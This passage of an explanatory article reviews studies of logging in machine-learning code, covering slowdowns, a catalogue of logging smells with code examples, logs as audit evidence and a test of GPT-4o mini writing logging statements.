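The figures for maintenance and confused users combine several narrower categories, so they may count some replies or reports more than once. Even so, user confusion dominates the problem reports, although few developers mentioned it when asked about the drawbacks of logging. A typical case is a warning that appears after an operation has succeeded.

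Logging can slow a program considerably. In Hive, a single logging statement ran thousands of times while the program compiled a complex query, and switching it off made execution 20% faster. Kafka developers found that low-level messages slowed the program even when disabled, because it prepared the values for each message before checking the logging level.

Logging can slow down machine learning programs that use a GPU. The GPU often works through a queue of calculations while the main program moves on. If the program logs a value that the GPU is still computing, it has to stop and wait for the result. One practitioner surveyed by Foalem and colleagues complained that many developers ignore this delay "and just pay the price".

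### Flaws in existing logging code

More logging also helps only if the entries are correct and clear. For the March 2026 paper, Foalem and colleagues therefore looked for logging smells in 444 of the journal version's 502 projects, leaving out the archived ones. They sampled 2,448 functions that contain logging statements. A language model, GPT-5-mini, examined each function and proposed at most one smell, and two of the authors reviewed its answers. The team identified 12 types of smell.

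| Type of smell | Kind | Share | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured logging | General | 15.5% | The program sets up its logger in the middle of its main code, so settings can clash |
| Ambiguous metrics | ML-specific | 13.5% | A metric has an unclear or wrong name |
| Log without context | General | 12.8% | The message is just "fail" |
| Print logging | General | 11.1% | `print` replaces a logging library |
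| Heavy data logging | ML-specific | 10.8% | The logging code does expensive calculations |
| Misrouted metric | ML-specific | 10.2% | A metric goes to a text log instead of the tracker |
| Incorrect log level | General | 9.8% | A failure appears as info |
| Misleading logging | General | 6.0% | A message reports something that may not have happened |
| Metric overwrite | ML-specific | 3.5% | A new value replaces an old one under the same name |
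| Print-based metrics | ML-specific | 3.2% | `print` shows a metric that the tracker never receives |
| Sensitive data | General | 2.3% | The log contains a password or access key |
| Missing hyperparameters | ML-specific | 1.3% | The record leaves out some settings |

In the paper's chart, 57.5% of the smells are general and 42.5% are ML-specific. These shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of the smells found, not of all the functions examined. The paper's text gives a different split, 71% and 29%.

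Foalem, Khomh and Li also leave unclear how many logging smells they found. In the abstract, they describe all 2,448 functions as "instances of logging smells", but their account of the first batch contradicts this. The model flagged 201 of the first 245 functions, and the reviewers accepted only 91 of those. The reviewers also found one smell among the 44 functions the model had passed as clean, bringing the total to 92 of 245, or about 38%. At that rate, the whole sample would contain roughly 900 smells, but the paper gives no total.

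Even 38% is a poor estimate for ML logging code in general, because the sample deliberately over-represents less common tools. It includes 114 of the 137 functions that use Neptune but only 477 of the 1,685 with info messages. The limit of one smell per function biases the figure in the opposite direction, since a function can have several.

The reviewers agreed well in the last batch, with a kappa of 0.82. But both started from the model's proposed label, which probably made agreement easier.

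### Two examples

One of the ambiguous metrics comes from this line:

```
mlflow.log_metric("train_".format(metric), valid_loss)
```

The first argument is the name under which MLflow stores the number, and the second is the number itself. The name suggests a result on the training data, but the value is the validation loss. In the earlier leaf example, the model had a training loss of 0.04 and a validation loss of 0.52 at epoch 30. This line would store 0.52 under a training name. A developer might then think the model had failed to learn its training images, and train it for longer. But the model had memorised those images, and training should have stopped sooner.

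The line as printed has a second fault, which Foalem, Khomh and Li don't mention. Python's `format` inserts text only where the string has a pair of braces, and this string has none, so the name is always `train_`, whichever metric the developer meant to record.

A survey respondent objected that a name that contradicts its value is misleading rather than ambiguous and belongs in a different category, which seems right. The paper's other example of an ambiguous metric, a value called "x", is less worrying. It comes from a function that creates a run for a user called "MrDuck", which looks like test code, where a meaningless name does little harm.

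The example of misleading logging comes from a function that loads a previously trained model. Part of such a model is a table that tells it where each patch of an image belongs. If the new model divides images into a different number of patches, the function has to resize the table. Simplified, the code is:

```
logging.info(f"Resizing spatial position embedding from {old} to {new}")
if new != old:
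    resize_table()
```

The message comes before the check, so it appears whether or not the table needs resizing. With the function's default of 196 patches, plus one extra entry, a model whose table already fits would produce "Resizing spatial position embedding from 197 to 197". Someone who only searched the log for "Resizing" could miss that the two numbers are the same and investigate a step that never happened. Moving the message below the `if` would fix this, and the same function already places its message about a second table there.

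Adding lines like these would increase the amount of logging and make debugging harder.

### How much the smells matter

Between 19 and 26 of the 27 practitioners surveyed agreed that each type in the catalogue was a smell. They were most worried about logging sensitive data, which 22 rated very or extremely relevant to address. They were more divided about `print`, and one respondent redirects its output to a file.

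Several respondents also defended heavy data logging. Foalem, Khomh and Li illustrate it with the function that sends eight training statistics to dowel, but one respondent doubted that calculating a few averages takes much time. The objection is fair, since the researchers didn't time the code.

People gave these opinions about harm just after reading a definition and an example of each smell. Their answers suggest that practitioners recognise the problems, but don't show how often a smell has delayed a repair or spoiled an experiment.

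Missing hyperparameters are the rarest smell in the code, even though respondents said they often encountered them and they matter most to the argument about repeating runs. The sampling method probably explains much of this mismatch, because the sample contains only functions that already log something and so leaves out training code that records nothing. Looking at a single function can also be misleading. In the paper's example, a training function receives its settings from elsewhere and logs only the results, but the code that called it may have already logged the settings.

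In the registered report, Foalem and colleagues predicted that mixing two kinds of library would lead to smells such as redundant, inconsistent and scattered records. Misrouted metrics fit that prediction. But the March paper doesn't compare smell rates in code that uses both kinds with rates in code that uses only one, so the prediction remains largely untested.

### Logs as evidence for an audit

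An audit checks whether a system meets requirements, such as treating different groups fairly. In their 2025 paper, Foalem and colleagues asked whether logs could supply the evidence continuously, so auditors wouldn't have to rely on occasional inspections. They studied 85 projects that use at least one of 20 libraries for privacy, fairness, explainability or security.

These projects called the libraries 5,733 times, and 89.3% of the calls were for privacy. However, more projects used the libraries for transparency and explainability (47) than for privacy (26), fairness (14) or security and safety (3). Only five projects covered more than one of these concerns.

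Most of the 340 logging statements in the paper's sample recorded no metric, and Foalem and colleagues report in their slides that none related to any of the four concerns. Such statements may still exist, but finding none in a sample of this size suggests that they make up no more than about 1% of logging statements.

However, the projects did calculate some of this information. In one credit-risk project, the developers saved fairness metrics to a CSV file, which an auditor could read as easily as a log. A project may therefore keep a record of fairness metrics even if its logging statements don't include them.

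Foalem and colleagues recommend that developers log several kinds of measure in addition to accuracy and hyperparameters:

- **Fairness:** the make-up of the training data, and measures that compare the model's results between groups. If a lending model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, the ratio is 0.75. Logging it every month would show whether the gap was growing.
- **Explainability:** measures such as SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction.
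- **Privacy:** epsilon and delta, the two numbers in a differential privacy guarantee. For any two datasets that differ in one person's data, the probability of any set of outcomes under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. Smaller values mean stronger protection.
- **Security:** the encryption method and how long encryption takes.

Foalem, Khomh and Li then surveyed 22 practitioners, 0.8% of the 2,735 they had emailed. Of these, 21 agreed that logging for fairness is vital to an audit, and 19 said the same of transparency. But when asked which measures they considered, documented or logged, 20 chose accuracy and similar metrics, two chose group fairness and two chose SHAP values. Nobody chose individual fairness, which concerns whether a model treats similar people alike. Respondents may have agreed more readily that such logging is useful because they weren't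 asked who would cover its cost.

Some of these records would be large or risky to keep. A model with 50 inputs that makes 10,000 predictions a day would produce 500,000 SHAP values a day. Comparing groups requires data on race, sex or age, and logging it for each person could create the smell that worried practitioners most. Logging totals for each group would avoid much of this risk. The recommendations also don't suit every project, since a model that identifies diseased leaves has no demographic groups to compare.

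Foalem, Khomh and Li acknowledge that testing, runtime monitoring and external audits can complement logging or sometimes replace it. They make a reasonable case that most logs in these projects would be of little use to a fairness auditor, but they did not compare audits with and without the proposed records.

### Letting a language model write the logging statements

If developers log too little because it takes effort, a language model could write some of the logging statements for them. Ruiz Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in 2025 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They took 4,073 Python files from 171 ML projects, removed the logging statements and asked the model to add its own. They then compared where the model logged with where the developers had.

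The model logged in 63.91% of the code blocks where developers had logged, and it wrote 5.15 times as many log statements as they had. The overlogging rate, the share of blocks where the model logged but the developers had not, was 82.66%, although it appears once in the text as 88.66%.

The model missed 36% of the blocks where developers had logged. The researchers report a lower figure, 4.75%, because their total also includes the many blocks where only the model logged. When both had logged in the same block, the model included only about 41% of the variables that the developers had recorded.

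The test treats the developers' choices as the standard, so it counts all of the model's extra statements as overlogging, even though some may be improvements if ML projects log too little. The researchers' closer look suggests that many were not very useful. Of the 328 extra statements they examined, 179 were at the start or end of a function, including one in a function that had not yet been written.

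Newer models are far more capable, so these rates are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The test also covered only Python's `logging` module, not experiment trackers, which matter most to the case for better ML logging. Practitioners in the March 2026 survey had mixed experiences with more recent tools. One said that language models write good experiment-tracking code, but another complained of ending up with "120 different semantically overlapping logs".

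Ruiz Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future tests should measure whether generated logs help developers debug a program or find the cause of a failure. The same tests would be just as useful for logs that people write.
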